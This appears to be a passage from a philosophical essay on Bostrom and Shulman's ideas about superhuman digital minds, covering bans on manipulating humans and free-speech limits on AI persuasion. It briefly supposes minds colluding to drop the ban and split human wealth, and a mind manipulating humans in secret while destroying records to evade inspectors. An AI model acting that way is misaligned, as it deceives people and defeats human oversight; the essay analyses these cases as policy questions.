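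Superhuman minds might also keep the rules as part of a bargain among themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humanity could reasonably control a significant share of all accessible resources, such as 10%. If humans owned that much, each group of superhuman minds would have reason to fear that a rival group would persuade humans to hand it over. A ban on manipulating humans would protect every group against this. But the same wealth would make cheating more tempting, and the groups could agree to drop the ban and divide the wealth among themselves.

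Superhuman minds would give up little by keeping the bargain. Bostrom and Shulman compare two ways of dividing resources between humans and minds that benefit from them far more than humans do. One gives those minds everything, and the other gives them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The difference would hardly matter to someone who cared only about total welfare. But in a world made so rich by digital minds, 0.01% might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. Letting humans think for themselves might require a similarly small sacrifice from superhuman minds. Even so, minds that saw no benefit in such a rule could still break it.

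Another reason is precedent, since any superhuman mind may one day live beside much stronger minds and would then want a well-established custom of leaving weaker minds their independence. Bostrom and Shulman make a related argument that future or distant civilisations of digital minds may judge humans by how we treated the earliest ones.

A mind might try to get the benefits of this custom by respecting humans in public and manipulating them in secret. Records would make that riskier, because a stronger successor could reread old conversations and find tricks that no human had noticed. A mind that expected such successors might therefore behave well even when today's inspectors posed no threat. This argument is much weaker for a mind that expects to remain the strongest or can destroy the records, and a successor might not care about precedent.

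### Do the rules violate free speech?

If digital minds have rights, limits on what they may tell humans restrict the speech of beings who may matter as much as humans do. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On this view, a law that silenced minds only because they run on computers would be hard to defend.

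But they add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For instance, the law might limit the political power of copies made illegally in huge numbers. A fair rule about persuasion would similarly depend on ability, so it would apply to a human who had acquired superhuman powers of persuasion but not to a digital mind of ordinary eloquence.

Bostrom and Shulman's comparison with campaign finance law supports limits on persuasion by superhuman minds. Campaign finance laws can stop a billionaire from drowning out everyone else without banning any opinion. Similarly, a law could limit how many voters a superhuman mind approached before a referendum on a dam, while still letting it publish its views for anyone to read.

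The comparison with campaign finance law is weaker for everyday conversation. A billionaire who has reached the spending limit can still argue with friends about religion as well as he can. A superhuman mind's advantage is its intelligence, so limiting that advantage means making it speak less well than it can, or only through a guardian AI. These laws are also contested among humans. American courts have upheld limits on donations to candidates but struck down limits on what people spend on their own political speech.

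Copying could also let digital minds get around limits on individuals. Bostrom and Shulman note that campaign finance laws may need revision because they rely on people being unable to coordinate very well. If each digital mind could approach a thousand voters, a thousand copies could approach a million. Related copies might therefore have to share one allowance, which fits Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that such copies could hold some rights and responsibilities jointly.

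How much a restriction hurts a mind depends partly on what that mind wants. Davis's campaign AIs, which need to post as humans need to breathe, would suffer badly under any limit. Developers could avoid creating minds with a strong need to persuade. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, but they also warn against designing minds to consent to misery. A mind that was content to speak through a guardian would have little reason to object if its life was otherwise good.

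Existing minds that did want to speak freely would have a stronger claim. Bostrom and Shulman think misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and a mind that had done nothing wrong would seem to deserve it at least as much. Humans could also let it say whatever it liked to other superhuman minds, who would be better able than humans to answer back.
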